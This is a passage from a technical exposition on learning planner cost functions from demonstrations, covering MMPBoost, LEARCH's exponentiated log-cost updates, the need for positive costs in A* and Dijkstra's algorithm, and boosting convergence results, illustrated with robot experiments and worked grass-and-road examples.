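The second experiment used data from laser scanners and colour and near-infrared cameras on a large off-road robot. An experienced operator drove the robot by remote control for several kilometres through difficult terrain. Ratliff and colleagues extracted 301 examples from the logs, each a map of the area within 10 metres of the robot. The features included ground slope and the colour and density of laser points at various heights.

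The expert's intended path was harder to determine here than on a satellite image, because a driver does not state a plan. The team assumed that the operator had intended the path driven over the next 10 metres, and the operator tried to react to new obstacles only at about that range. To account for the operator's knowledge of more distant ground, the planner added to each local path's cost the cost of reaching the goal from its end, computed from overhead data. Without that term, the learner would have to attribute a turn toward a distant goal to something in the nearest 10 metres.

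MMPBoost started from the feature maps of the robot's hand-engineered cost system and added classification trees with eight leaves. Within a few rounds, its average loss fell below that of the engineered system, which had taken weeks to tune in the field. In one example, the operator followed a narrow trail through trees. The planner took a short cut through dense woods when it used the engineered costs, but stayed on the trail when it used the learned ones.

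The comparison gives the learned system an advantage, though. Ratliff and colleagues plot the loss over the examples in the data set and mention no held-out examples. The loss also measures agreement with this operator, which the engineers had not tuned for. The comparison shows that boosted features can fit the operator's choices better than the engineered costs did, but it doesn't show how well they would do on another drive.

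### A quick planner that guides a slow one

In the third experiment, a footstep planner for a legged robot supplied the demonstrations. This planner searches over individual foot placements, which gives good routes but takes too long for replanning while the robot is moving. Ratliff and colleagues ran it on randomly generated terrain and recorded the path of the robot's body. MMPBoost, with ten-leaf trees, then learned costs under which a simple two-dimensional planner reproduced these body paths from the height map.

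The simple planner then served as a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal that A* uses to decide which options to explore first. An estimate that never exceeds the true cost guarantees the lowest-cost path, but if it is far too low, the search explores many dead ends. The learned heuristic gives up this guarantee to make the search faster. Mistakes in the learned costs do limited damage here because the footstep planner still checks every step.

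The table compares the learned heuristic with two others, the straight-line distance to the goal and a two-dimensional planner with hand-engineered costs. The speedup is the number of nodes searched with the other heuristic divided by the number searched with the learned one, so it does not measure running time. The extra cost is roughly the number of additional footsteps. "Inflated" means the team multiplied the heuristic by about 2.5, a common practice that makes the search greedier.

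| Robot and setting | Rival heuristic | Mean speedup (standard deviation) | Mean extra cost (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged, not inflated | Straight line | 123 (271) | 0.9 (10.1) |
| Two-legged, not inflated | Engineered | 20 (33) | −0.7 (6.7) |
| Two-legged, inflated | Straight line | 10.6 (17.5) | 9.8 (11.8) |
| Four-legged, inflated | Straight line | 2.2 (2.2) | 3.7 (7.4) |
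| Four-legged, inflated | Engineered | 3.5 (4.1) | −4.3 (8.9) |

A speedup can't be negative, so a standard deviation twice the mean implies that a minority of very large values raises the average. The typical speedup must be well below 123. Still, the learned heuristic searched fewer nodes than either alternative on each of 90 held-out two-legged problems without inflation.

The largest average gains come from best-first search, which follows the heuristic alone and ignores the cost already spent. With the learned heuristic, the two-legged planner searched 273 times fewer nodes on average than with the straight-line heuristic, with a standard deviation of 1,602, and the four-legged planner searched about 1,100 times fewer. These figures partly measure how badly the straight-line heuristic can fail, since it often causes long delays by getting the search stuck behind an obstacle. In the inflated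 setting that people use in practice, the gain for the four-legged robot was a factor of two to four. Ratliff and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the robot's orientation, which matters more when planning for four legs.

None of these comparisons includes linear MMP, so they support learning a heuristic from demonstrations more than they support boosted features in particular.

### The objection from FIRL

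*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced a rival method, FIRL, which alternates between finding rewards for the states and building features that explain those rewards. Levine, Popović and Koltun object that MMPBoost never discards a feature, so irrelevant ones stay in the cost. They also object that its classifier is trained only on the demonstrated path and the current optimal path, while FIRL considers the entire state space when it finds rewards.

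They tested both methods in a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. One simulated expert, the "lawful" driver, avoids speeding in the right lane, and the other, the "outlaw", avoids speeding near police cars. MMPBoost used trees of depth 5 and ran for 8 rounds. Levine and colleagues also tried two versions that began with a single feature, either an indicator for the lowest speed or one for the middle lane, and ran for 16 rounds. The trees could still draw on all the features. These are the results for the lawful driver:

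| Method | Actions unlike the expert's | Distance from the expert's feature totals | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from the speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost, starting from the lane feature | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.50 |
| MMPBoost, all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Linear MMP, all features | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |

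With all the features, boosting did no better than linear MMP, and the car soon slowed to the lowest speed. The outlaw results follow the same pattern. MMPBoost got 26.7 per cent of actions wrong, linear MMP 27.2 per cent and FIRL 24.2 per cent.

The objection about irrelevant features is convincing. The λ term makes useless weights small but rarely zero, and with enough useless features the small contributions add up. Starting from one relevant feature removes most of them, and it restored the right average speed. But Levine and colleagues chose the speed feature because they knew the other methods got it wrong, which a user with a new problem would not know. Even with this help, the lawful car sometimes sped in the right lane and the outlaw often sped past police cars, so the average speed of 2.41 matched even though the behaviour was wrong.

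The rest of the state space does affect the weights, so the two-path objection is only partly right. The planner's path changes from round to round, so eight rounds can supply eight different planned paths for each demonstration. The refit between rounds adds many more, each the lowest-cost of all the paths on its map. On the three-terrain map, the classifier's data contained no rock, but the refit still found the rock shortcut and assigned it the correct cost.

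It does not affect the choice of feature in a given round. An irrelevant feature can tie with the relevant one, as density and roughness did on the grass map. If the learner picks the irrelevant feature and no training map exposes the mistake, the cost function will still contain it on the next stretch of highway. More demonstrations would help, since fewer accidental correlations hold across all of them, and so would a weak learner restricted to very few splits.

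MMPBoost again did worse than other methods in a later comparison, as did LEARCH. Levine, Popović and Koltun tested both on simulated grid worlds and highways in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, and three methods consistently did better: FIRL, their own new method, and the maximum entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. The maximum entropy method is linear in the features, so learned features can't explain its lead over MMPBoost. Part of the explanation may be that Levine and colleagues drew many of their demonstrations from the maximum entropy model, which favors methods that assume it, although they also used human driving. FIRL did poorly when the experts were imperfect, learning an overly complicated reward that made their mistakes optimal.

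### Why its developers replaced it

By 2009 the Carnegie Mellon group had moved from MMPBoost to LEARCH. Ratliff and colleagues call MMPBoost harder to implement and slower to converge. They consider it more important that LEARCH tends to reach better solutions. Their plots compare LEARCH with linear MMP rather than with MMPBoost, so the claim about better solutions is based on the group's experience with LEARCH and MMPBoost. Exponentiated LEARCH keeps every cost positive by construction, which removed the main reason for fitting a linear model inside the loop.

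LEARCH keeps one part of the idea. When linear weak learners stop making progress, it can fit a single tree and add it as a feature, and later linear rounds adjust that feature's weight.

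## Exponentiated updates that keep costs positive

Functional gradient updates can lower a learned cost to zero or below. On the grass map, the expert drives over 6 cells of road to avoid a shortcut across 4 cells of grass. Four additive steps of 0.25 would lower the cost of that road to 0, and a fifth would lower it to −0.25. Planners such as A* cannot work with costs like these. Linear MMP handles this by correcting the weights, and a cruder method sets a minimum cost. LEARCH instead adds its weak learners to the logarithm of the cost function, called the log-cost.

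### Why planners need positive costs

Dijkstra's algorithm expands the cells of a map in order of their cost from the start. When it expands a cell, it treats the route that led there as the lowest-cost one, because every other route it is still exploring already costs at least as much, and that cost cannot decrease. This reasoning fails if a cell can have a negative cost. Suppose one route to the goal crosses a single cell of cost 2, and a longer route crosses a cell of cost 3 and then a cell of cost −2. The longer route costs only 1, but the algorithm reaches the goal at a cost of 2 before it expands the cell of cost 3, so it returns the higher-cost route.

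If some cells have negative costs, there may be no lowest-cost path. When two neighbouring cells cost 0.5 and −0.75, each round trip between them lowers the path's total by 0.25, so repeating the trip can make the total as low as one likes. Ratliff and colleagues gave this reason in 2006 for requiring strictly positive costs, and added that A* also needs them for its heuristic. A common heuristic is the straight-line distance to the goal times the lowest cost of any cell, which never exceeds the true remaining cost. If the lowest cost is zero, this estimate is zero everywhere, and A* searches as widely as Dijkstra's algorithm.

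Adding the same constant to every cell would make the costs positive, but it can also change which path is cheapest. If each road cell costs −0.25 and each grass cell 0.25, the six-cell road route costs −1.5 and the four-cell shortcut across the grass costs 1. Adding 1.5 to every cell brings the totals to 7.5 and 7, and the planner switches to the shortcut because it has fewer cells.

### Correcting the weights or cutting off low costs

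Linear MMP restricts the weights to those that give every cell of the training maps at least some minimum cost m. If an update breaks this rule, the program finds the cell that falls furthest below the minimum and moves the weights just far enough to repair it. With f for the feature vector of that cell, the correction is

w ← w + (m − wᵀf) f / ‖f‖²,

and the program repeats it for the next worst cell until none is left. This is only an approximate projection onto the allowed weights. It is good enough for the convergence results on linear MMP, which require only that the correction never moves the weights further from any allowed set of weights.

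For features that are never negative, Ratliff and colleagues also suggest keeping the weights nonnegative by setting any negative weight to zero. This projection is exact and takes almost no computation, but it prevents any feature from lowering a cost. A road detector could not lower the cost of road, so an engineer would have to supply a detector of everything except road.

Projection can also make the costs too similar. Suppose the features are a constant and the brightness, which is 0.6 for road, 0.4 for grass, and 1 for a tin roof somewhere on a training map. For road to cost less than grass, the cost has to fall with brightness, so the roof has the lowest cost of all, and that cost must stay above zero. Brightness drops by 0.4 from roof to road and by 0.6 from roof to grass, so grass costs less than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much as road, whatever the weights are. The expert's choice on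 the grass map requires a ratio above 1.5, so a single roof that no path goes near prevents linear MMP from learning that choice.

Truncation replaces every cost below m with m, which removes the limit that the roof imposed. The function 13 − 20 × brightness gives road a cost of 1 and grass a cost of 5, and the roof's value of −7 becomes m. But all terrain with raw values below m then costs the same. If the program keeps the raw values, later corrections can also take many steps to have any effect. With m = 0.1, a terrain whose raw value has sunk to −2 needs nine upward steps of 0.25 before its cost changes.

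Truncation works for any function, including the sums of trees to which projection doesn't easily carry over.

### From gradient descent to a multiplicative update

The third way to keep costs positive changes the update itself. Ordinary gradient descent on a list of weights solves a small minimisation problem at each step. With g for the gradient at the current weights wₜ, the next weights minimise

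gᵀ(w − wₜ) + (1/2α) ‖w − wₜ‖².

The left-hand term is the first-order estimate of the change in the objective, and the other term penalises moving far from wₜ. Setting the derivative to zero gives g + (w − wₜ)/α = 0, or w = wₜ − αg, which is the usual gradient descent rule with step size α.

Exponentiated gradient descent, which Jyrki Kivinen and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1997, keeps the left-hand term and replaces the squared distance by an unnormalised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference between lists of positive numbers:

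Σⱼ [ wⱼ log(wⱼ/wₜⱼ) − wⱼ + wₜⱼ ], divided by α.

The derivative of the bracket with respect to wⱼ is log(wⱼ/wₜⱼ). Setting the whole derivative to zero gives gⱼ + (1/α) log(wⱼ/wₜⱼ) = 0, so

wⱼ = wₜⱼ e^(−αgⱼ).

Each weight is multiplied by a positive number, so it can never reach zero. The KL penalty for a given increase is also smaller when the weight is larger. Raising a weight from 1 to 2 gives a divergence of 0.39, while raising one from 10 to 11 gives only 0.05, although the squared distance is the same. Large weights therefore move easily in absolute terms, and the method tends to produce a few large values and many small ones.

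Ratliff and colleagues carry this over to functions by analogy, and say that a formal derivation is too technical for their paper. The cost c(f) of each feature vector f plays the part of a weight, and the weak learner h plays the part of −g, because it approximates the downhill direction. The update is

c(f) ← c(f) e^(αh(f)), or equivalently log c(f) ← log c(f) + αh(f).

The cost starts at 1 everywhere, so the log-cost is the sum of all the weak learners so far, each multiplied by its step size. The planner uses the exponential of that sum, so the cost stays positive on both training and new maps, whatever values the weak learners output.

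LEARCH weights each data point by its plain visitation count, whereas ordinary gradient descent on the log-cost would also multiply that weight by the point's current cost. The extra factor comes from the chain rule, since the slope of the objective with respect to log c(f) is c(f) times its slope with respect to c(f). With that factor, one visit to a cell of cost 50 would count as much as fifty visits to cells of cost 1. The objective is no longer convex in the log-cost, but Ratliff and colleagues prove that an update along the exact gradient still moves in a descent direction.

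They also describe robustness to many irrelevant features as the key benefit of exponentiated gradient descent, apart from positivity. That benefit concerns the weights on features and doesn't automatically carry over to LEARCH, where the costs of all but a few feature vectors stay small. A weak learner can still split on an irrelevant feature.

Hengel's linear version of LEARCH stays closer to the original rule. Its cost is a weighted sum of features, and each update multiplies the weights by exponentials. The weights start at 1 and stay positive, and its 16 bell-shaped features are never negative, so the cost stays positive too. However, no feature can lower the cost, as with the sign constraint on MMP's weights.

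### The grass map again

The two-leaf tree fitted earlier outputs −1 for road and +1 for grass. With a step of 0.25, the exponentiated update multiplies the cost of road by e^(−0.25) and that of grass by e^0.25, so the new costs are 0.779 and 1.284. The objective falls from 3 to 6 × 0.779 − 4 × 1.284 + 1, or about 0.54. The ordinary planner already chooses the road, which costs 4.67 against 5.14 for the shortcut. But the loss-augmented cost of the shortcut is only 4.14, so the loss-augmented planner still chooses it, and the next iteration produces the same training data and the same tree.

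After the next step, the cost is 0.607 for road and 1.649 for grass. The demonstrated path costs 3.64 and the shortcut costs 5.59 even after the loss field is subtracted, so the planner returns the demonstrated path. The planned and demonstrated visits then cancel, so the gradient is zero and learning stops.

The additive rule does almost as well here. After one step it gives road a cost of 0.75 and grass a cost of 1.25, with an objective of 0.5, and it satisfies the margin after two steps. The two rules give nearly the same costs for small steps, because e^x is close to 1 + x when x is small. But with a single step of 1, the additive rule gives road a cost of 0 and grass a cost of 2, while the exponentiated rule gives 0.37 and 2.72.

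Suppose that updates from other maps kept raising the cost of grass and lowering the cost of road. The table shows how steps of 0.25 would change the two costs and the dynamic range, the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest.

| Steps | Additive: road | Additive: grass | Additive: range | Exponentiated: road | Exponentiated: grass | Exponentiated: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 1.6 |
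| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 7 | 0.47 | 2.12 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | none | 0.37 | 2.72 | 7.4 |
| 8 | −1 | 3 | none | 0.14 | 7.39 | 55 |

While its costs stay positive, the additive rule gives the wider range (the ratio of highest to lowest cost), because its lowest cost is approaching zero. Truncating costs at 0.1 keeps them positive, but the range then grows by a fixed amount per step, reaching 20 after four steps, 30 after eight and 40 after twelve. The exponentiated rule multiplies the range by the same factor at each step, so it reaches 7.4, 55 and 403 after the same numbers of steps. Raising a hazard's cost from 1 to 100 takes 396 additive steps of 0.25 but only 19 exponentiated ones.

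The trees' outputs stay between −1 and +1, so each round can widen the range of costs by a factor of at most e^(2α). With a step size α of 0.25, twenty rounds can widen it by a factor of at most e^10, about 22,000.

### Negative costs from the loss field

Even with a positive cost function, the map used in training can have zero or negative costs, because loss-augmented planning subtracts the loss field. LEARCH starts with a cost of 1 everywhere, and the simplest loss field is 1 on every cell off the demonstrated path, so all those cells have an augmented cost of 0 in the first round. After one step of 0.25 on the grass map, each cell of a road far from the demonstrated path has an augmented cost of 0.779 − 1 = −0.221. A path could go back and forth between two of these cells and lower its total cost by 0.44 with each round trip.

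The objective is still well defined in this case because, for planning on a map, Ratliff and colleagues consider only paths without cycles. There are finitely many of these, so at least one must have the lowest cost. But A* and Dijkstra's algorithm can't be relied on to find it. When a loop can lower the total cost, finding the lowest-cost path without repeated cells is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

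The published algorithms do not specify how to keep costs from becoming negative when the loss is subtracted. The 2009 listing subtracts the loss from the exponentiated costs and passes the result directly to the planner. The 2015 listing in *An Invitation to Imitation* does the same, but makes the loss optional. Silver and colleagues call a subroutine for loss-augmented planning without giving its details. Hengel's listing subtracts the loss and plans on the result without guarding against negative values. Anyone implementing LEARCH has to choose a fix, and the choice affects what the algorithm learns.

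One option is to truncate the augmented costs at a small positive value, but this shrinks the loss on every cell where the loss exceeds the cost. The objective is then an upper bound only on the reduced loss, and the margin is weakest on low-cost terrain, such as a second road parallel to the one the expert took.

Another option is to start from a higher cost, say 10, while keeping losses at 1 or below. With steps of 0.25, a terrain's cost then needs ten downward steps to fall below 1. But the margin has less effect at higher costs. On the grass map, grass must cost at least 1.75 times as much as road if road costs 1. If road costs 10, a ratio of 1.525 is enough, barely above the 1.5 at which the planner switches routes.

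Smaller losses, like higher costs, make negative augmented costs less likely. In the satellite-image experiments, Ratliff and colleagues used a loss averaged over the cells of the path. If they divided the loss by a fixed length of 200 cells during training, no cell would have a loss above 0.005, and negative augmented costs would be rare. This may be why the papers don't mention the problem.

### A log-linear cost

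The simplest weak learner for the log-cost is a linear function, h(f) = uᵀf. A sum of linear functions is linear, so after any number of rounds the cost has the form

c(f) = e^(wᵀf).

Computing a cost takes one weighted sum and one exponential no matter how long the training was. This is useful on a robot that has to assign costs to new terrain as it drives.

The least-squares fit has an explicit solution. It chooses u to maximise

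uᵀ Σ v y f − ½ uᵀ (Σ v f fᵀ) u,

where the sums run over the training data, v is a data point's weight and y its label. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = C⁻¹ Σ v y f, with C = Σ v f fᵀ. The sum Σ v y f is the total of each feature on the loss-augmented paths minus its total on the demonstrated paths, which is the MMP update direction again. The whole update is

w ← w − η C⁻¹ Σᵢ Fᵢ(μᵢ − μᵢ*), with C = Σᵢ Fᵢ diag(μᵢ + μᵢ*) Fᵢᵀ,

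where η is the step size and diag turns the combined visitation counts of the two paths into a diagonal matrix. Ratliff and colleagues call C an adaptive whitening matrix. It records how large each feature is on the visited cells and how strongly the features vary together, and it changes from round to round as the planned paths change.

With a constant and the vegetation density as features, road on the grass map is (1, 0) and grass is (1, 0.6). The feature totals of the shortcut minus those of the demonstrated path are (−2, 2.4). Linear MMP uses this direction directly, which changes road by −2 and grass by −2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = −0.56. This lowers the cost of grass, which should rise, and makes progress only because it lowers the cost of road more. The whitening matrix has rows (10, 2.4) and (2.4, 1.44), and multiplying the direction by its inverse gives (−1, 3.33). The new direction changes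 road by −1 and grass by +1, the same changes the tree made.

Whitening also removes the sensitivity to units described earlier and makes the update insensitive to any invertible linear recombination of the features, such as replacing two colour channels with their sum and difference.

The inverse exists only if the visited cells vary enough. With fifty features and two paths that cross only two kinds of terrain, many different weight vectors fit equally well and C has no inverse. Hengel's regression includes a penalty for moving far from the current weights, which makes the solution unique. This penalty depends on the units of the weights, though, so it brings back some of the sensitivity to units.

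Exponentiating a linear function makes extrapolation riskier. Suppose the training paths cover slopes up to 10 degrees, and a learned weight of 0.2 per degree gives a cost of 1 on flat ground and 7.4 at 10 degrees. At 40 degrees the cost is about 3,000, whereas a linear cost through the same two points would reach only 27. For slope, the steeper extrapolation is probably better. Extrapolating toward low costs can be dangerous. If the log-linear cost on the map with the tin roof has learned the road and grass costs of 0.607 and 1.649 from brightness alone, it gives the roof a cost of 0.08, so crossing seven cells of roof costs the planner less than crossing one cell of road.

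### The comparison with linear MMP

Ratliff and colleagues compared the log-linear cost with linear MMP twice, both times on overhead images but with different arrangements.

| | Grey-image test | Test with richer features |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Blurred copies of a grey satellite image | Colour classes, multispectral and texture features |
| Training of linear MMP | Subgradient steps on the weights | Boosting with linear weak learners |
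| How MMP kept costs positive | Approximate projection | Truncation |
| Measure | Value of the objective | Loss on validation paths |
| Result | Log-linear LEARCH better after 20 iterations than MMP after 300 | Log-linear LEARCH clearly lower |

The grey-image test shows a large practical gain, since each iteration runs the planner once per map. But it can't show that exponentiation caused the gain, because the log-linear method also had the whitening matrix. Linear MMP, which planned by distance alone in this test, was also subject to a projection that can flatten the costs, as happened with the tin roof.

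The test with richer features is a cleaner comparison. Both methods boosted linear weak learners, and truncation removed the limit that projection places on the ratio of two costs, so the methods differed mainly in whether they exponentiated or truncated the sum. The exponentiated sum still performed better on validation paths. There is only one curve per method, from a single application, so the size of the advantage elsewhere is uncertain.

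Silver and colleagues, from the same laboratory, are less enthusiastic in a later paper, where they say that LEARCH with linear weak learners gives almost the same solution as linear MMP, apart from the effect of exponentiation. The two accounts are compatible, because exponentiation does not change how terrains rank by cost. On the map of trees, road and rock, a log-linear cost for road is the geometric mean of the costs for trees and rock (the square root of their product), so it cannot make road the cheapest either.

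Linear and log-linear costs differ in the values they assign to intermediate terrain. Suppose a single feature is 0 on asphalt, 0.5 on gravel and 1 on boulders, and the right costs are 1, 10 and 100. A log-linear cost fits all three, but a linear cost that is right for asphalt and boulders gives gravel a cost of 50.5, about five times too high. If the right costs were 1, 2 and 3, the linear cost would be exact and the log-linear one would give gravel 1.73, which is only slightly too low. A log-linear cost therefore helps much more when the range of costs is wide than it hurts when the range is narrow.

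### How much range a planner needs

Ratliff and colleagues justify the preference for a few high costs and many low ones by their belief that costs in robotics vary enormously. There is a good argument for this preference. Doubling every cost leaves every planned path unchanged, so only the ratios between costs matter, and a multiplicative update changes those ratios directly. The ratios also have to be large. Crusher's waypoints lay 200 to 1,000 metres apart, and one of its cost maps had cells of 60 centimetres. For the planner to choose an extra kilometre of easy ground over a single dangerous cell, that cell must cost more than 1,600 times as much as an easy one.

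The footstep experiments with a four-legged robot offer some support for exponentiation on a task that did not require positive costs. The program chose the next foothold by computing the cost of all 961 candidate locations and taking the lowest, which works with costs of any sign. The loss was half the squared distance from the expert's foothold, scaled by a constant. It has no upper limit, so distant candidates needed very high costs to satisfy the margin. Ratliff and colleagues report that exponentiated LEARCH could use this simple loss, whereas their 2007 experiment without exponentiation generalised only when the loss stayed between 0 and 1. The later experiment also had better terrain features, which may explain part of the difference.

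A wide range of costs also causes problems. Crusher's planner computes the cost of each position by averaging over a window of cells, and in a window of 25 cells, one cell wrongly assigned a cost of 1,000 raises the average by 40. A single sensor error can therefore keep the planner from using a passable gap. The straight-line heuristic also becomes less useful, because it has to assume the lowest cost on the map. If a few cells of road cost 0.01 and the rest of the ground costs 1, the estimate for open ground is a hundredth of the true cost, and A* searches nearly as much of the map as Dijkstra's algorithm would.

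## Whether and how fast the updates converge

Someone who says that LEARCH converges may mean any of three things:

- A small enough step lowers the training objective.
- Repeated steps bring the objective down to its minimum.
- The planner then behaves well on maps outside the training set.

Updates that keep lowering the objective can still stall well above its minimum, and costs that fit the training maps perfectly can fail on new ones. Ratliff and colleagues proved a descent result for exponentiated steps in 2009, and Grubb and Bagnell worked out in 2011 when boosting with additive steps reaches the minimum. The firmest results about performance on new maps are for linear costs.

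### Exact exponentiated steps point downhill

Let g(f) be the functional gradient at feature vector f, which is positive where the expert goes more often than the planner. If LEARCH could follow g exactly, it would multiply c(f) by e^(−αg(f)), which changes the cost by

v(f) = c(f) [ e^(−αg(f)) − 1 ].

Ratliff and colleagues prove that v has a positive inner product with −g, so the step points at least partly downhill. The inner product adds up this quantity over all feature vectors:

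−g(f) v(f) = c(f) g(f) [ 1 − e^(−αg(f)) ].

The bracket has the same sign as g(f), because the exponential is below 1 where g(f) is positive and above 1 where g(f) is negative. Their product is therefore positive wherever g(f) is nonzero. Since c(f) is also positive, the sum is positive unless the gradient is zero everywhere. To first order, the objective changes by the inner product of g and v, so a small enough step lowers it.

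On the grass map, the gradient is +6 for road and −4 for grass. A step with α = 0.05 multiplies the cost of road by e^(−0.3), giving 0.741, and the cost of grass by e^0.2, giving 1.221. The objective falls from 3 to 0.56.

The proof requires the gradient to have finite values instead of impulses, because e raised to an impulse has no meaning. Treating the cost function as a list of numbers, one for each feature vector on the training maps, meets this requirement. But the theorem does not cover LEARCH's actual updates, which follow a weak learner instead of the gradient. An exponentiated step along a weak learner can increase the objective.

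Suppose that after earlier rounds, trees and rock have a cost of 0.2 per cell and road has a cost of 1. The planner crosses 4 cells of trees and 4 of rock, for a total of 1.6, and the expert crosses 3 cells of road, for a total of 3. The weak learner is a classification tree with one split on brightness, so road must share a leaf with either trees or rock. The shared leaf contains 4 visits labeled +1 and 3 labeled −1, so the tree outputs +1 everywhere. An additive step then adds 8α to the total for the planned path and only 3α to the total for the demonstrated path, which lowers the objective. An exponentiated step multiplies both totals by e^α, which widens the gap of 1.4 between them and raises the objective.

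Multiplying each data point's weight by its current cost would prevent this, because the 3 road visits at a cost of 1 would then outweigh the 4 visits at 0.2. LEARCH probably works without this factor most of the time because a tree with more leaves, or a small neural network, can usually distinguish the two paths.

The theorem also does not apply at a kink, where two paths tie. A step that raises the cost of one path can increase the objective because of the other, no matter how small the step is.

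### Convex in the cost but not in the log-cost

The objective is convex in the cost function c, but LEARCH adds its weak learners to the log-cost. Suppose the expert crosses one cell of road, whose cost stays at 1, to avoid one cell of grass with cost c and loss 1. The objective is then max(0, 1 − (c − 1)), or max(0, 2 − c), which is a falling straight line followed by a flat one. This is a convex function of c. With s for the log-cost of grass, it becomes max(0, 2 − e^s):

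| Log-cost s | Cost e^s | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.135 | 1.865 |
| −0.653 | 0.520 | 1.480 |
| 0.693 | 2 | 0 |

The middle log-cost lies halfway between the other two, so a convex objective would be at most 0.932 there, the average of the two outer values. The objective is 1.480, so it is not convex in the log-cost.

Optimizing over the log-cost instead of the cost does no harm if every feature vector has its own cost. The exponential is continuous and strictly increasing, so a small change in the log-cost corresponds to a small change in the cost, and vice versa. If no small change to the log-cost improves the objective, no small change to the cost does either, and the point is a global minimum because the objective is convex in the cost.

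The harm comes when different terrains share parameters. Let the cost be e^(wb), where b is the brightness relative to road: −1 for trees, 0 for road and 1 for rock. On one map, the expert crosses one cell of road to avoid one cell of rock, and on another, two cells of road to avoid one cell of trees. If the loss is 1 on each avoided cell, the objective is

½ [ max(0, 2 − e^w) + max(0, 3 − e^(−w)) ].

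The lowest value is 0.83, at w = −1.099, where the planner gets the trees right and the rock wrong. Another local minimum, with a value of 1.25, is at w = 0.693, where the planner gets the rock right and the trees wrong. Small steps from w = 0.1 converge to the worse minimum. At w = 0, where LEARCH starts, the gradient is zero, so the weight does not move.

Despite such traps, the log-linear cost overtook linear MMP within 20 iterations on grey images. Letting the demonstrated path move within a corridor, to handle imperfect demonstrations, introduces further non-convexity.

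### The edge of a set of weak learners

Grubb and Bagnell analyse additive boosting as gradient descent with an error in each step, because a weak learner replaces the gradient. They measure the error by the edge. A set H of weak learners has edge γ, a number from 0 to 1, if for every gradient g that the algorithm projects there is some h in H with

⟨g, h⟩ ≥ γ ‖g‖ ‖h‖.

Here ⟨g, h⟩ is the average of g times h over the data points, and ‖g‖ is the square root of ⟨g, g⟩. The edge γ is therefore a lower bound on the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the best weak learner. For least-squares fitting, the equivalent condition is ‖g − h‖² ≤ (1 − γ²)‖g‖², so the fit leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ² of the gradient's squared length unexplained.

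On the grass map with gravel, the gradient is 6 for road, 0 for gravel and −4 for grass. The best two-leaf regression tree outputs 6 for road and −2 for both gravel and grass. Its squared errors add up to 8, and the gradient's squared length is 52, so γ is about 0.92 for this gradient. The edge of H may be much lower, because it depends on the worst gradient that can arise.

For classifiers with outputs of −1 and +1, a positive edge is equivalent to the usual boosting requirement that, for every weighting of the data, some classifier does better than guessing. But the edge can be much smaller than the classifier's advantage over guessing. If the best classifier always has a weighted error of at most ½ − δ/2, Grubb and Bagnell's proof guarantees an edge of only δ/√n on n data points. For an error of 45 per cent and 10,000 data points, the guaranteed edge is 0.001.

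Hu, Sun and colleagues (2017) point out in *Gradient Boosting on Stochastic Data Streams* that a positive edge is also necessary. If every weak learner is orthogonal to the target function, no weighted sum of them can approximate it.

### A geometric rate for smooth objectives

Ordinary boosting converges fast if the objective R curves neither too much nor too little. Strong smoothness with constant L means that at any point R lies below a parabola that touches it there and has curvature L. Strong convexity with constant κ means that R lies above such a parabola with curvature κ. For a step size of 1/L, the gap to the minimum R* after T rounds satisfies

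R_T − R* ≤ (1 − γ²κ/L)^T (R₀ − R*).

In the proof, smoothness guarantees that each round lowers R by at least γ²‖g‖²/(2L). Strong convexity bounds the gradient from below in terms of the remaining gap, ‖g‖² ≥ 2κ(R − R*), so each round removes at least a fraction γ²κ/L of that gap.

If κ/L is 0.5, the gap is guaranteed to shrink a hundredfold within 9 rounds for an edge of 0.92, 228 rounds for an edge of 0.2, and about 9 million rounds for an edge of 0.001. Boosting often converges faster than this.

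### Where ordinary boosting stalls

The geometric rate depends on smoothness, and Grubb and Bagnell show with a small example that ordinary boosting can fail without it. Let q be the function to learn, with values at only two data points, and let the objective be

2|q(x₁)| + |q(x₂)|.

Each weak learner changes q at only one of the two points. This set has a good edge, about 0.71, because the larger entry of any gradient is always at least 1/√2 of the gradient's length. Suppose q starts at 1 at both points. The gradient is (2, 1), and the nearest weak learner is the one that changes q(x₁). When q(x₁) passes zero, the gradient becomes (−2, 1), and that weak learner is still the nearest. Even with smaller steps, the algorithm keeps moving q(x₁) back and forth across zero while q(x₂) stays at 1, so the objective never falls below 1.

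With the smooth objective 2q(x₁)² + q(x₂)², the gradient would be (4q(x₁), 2q(x₂)). The x₁ entry shrinks as q(x₁) approaches zero, so the algorithm eventually switches to x₂.

Grubb and Bagnell give a less convincing example in the conference version of the paper. Its weak learners cannot change q(x₂) at all, so no algorithm could succeed with them. In the example above, the weak learners are adequate, and the algorithm fails because of how it chooses among them. Hu and colleagues adapt the example above to data points that arrive one at a time, and the total excess loss grows in proportion to the number of data points, however many weak learners the algorithm uses.

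The MMP objective has kinks too, because it is a maximum of affine functions. Its gradient is a difference of visitation counts, which does not shrink as the planner gets closer to being right. On the grass map, the gradient is (6, −4) whether the objective is 3 or 0.01, and then it drops to zero. The objective also has no curvature between the kinks, so it is not strongly convex. LEARCH lacks the λ term that supplies this curvature in linear MMP.

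A planner can therefore produce much the same stall. Suppose one demonstration requires gravel to cost at least 2, another requires it to cost at most 2.1, and violating either requirement gives a net count of 6 gravel cells. On a third map, the planner crosses one cell of mud that the expert avoids. With additive steps of 0.25, the cost of gravel jumps between 1.9 and 2.15, and in every round its net count of 6 outweighs the 1 for mud. If each weak learner can change the cost of only one terrain, the cost of mud won't change until the steps are small enough for gravel to settle between 2 and 2.1. This suggests shrinking the steps over time, as Ratliff and colleagues do in linear MMP. Their step in round t is a constant divided by t + m or by the square root of t + m, where m is a constant that delays the shrinking. The steps have to approach zero, but their sum must be infinite, or the algorithm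 could stop short of the minimum.

### Repeated and residual projection

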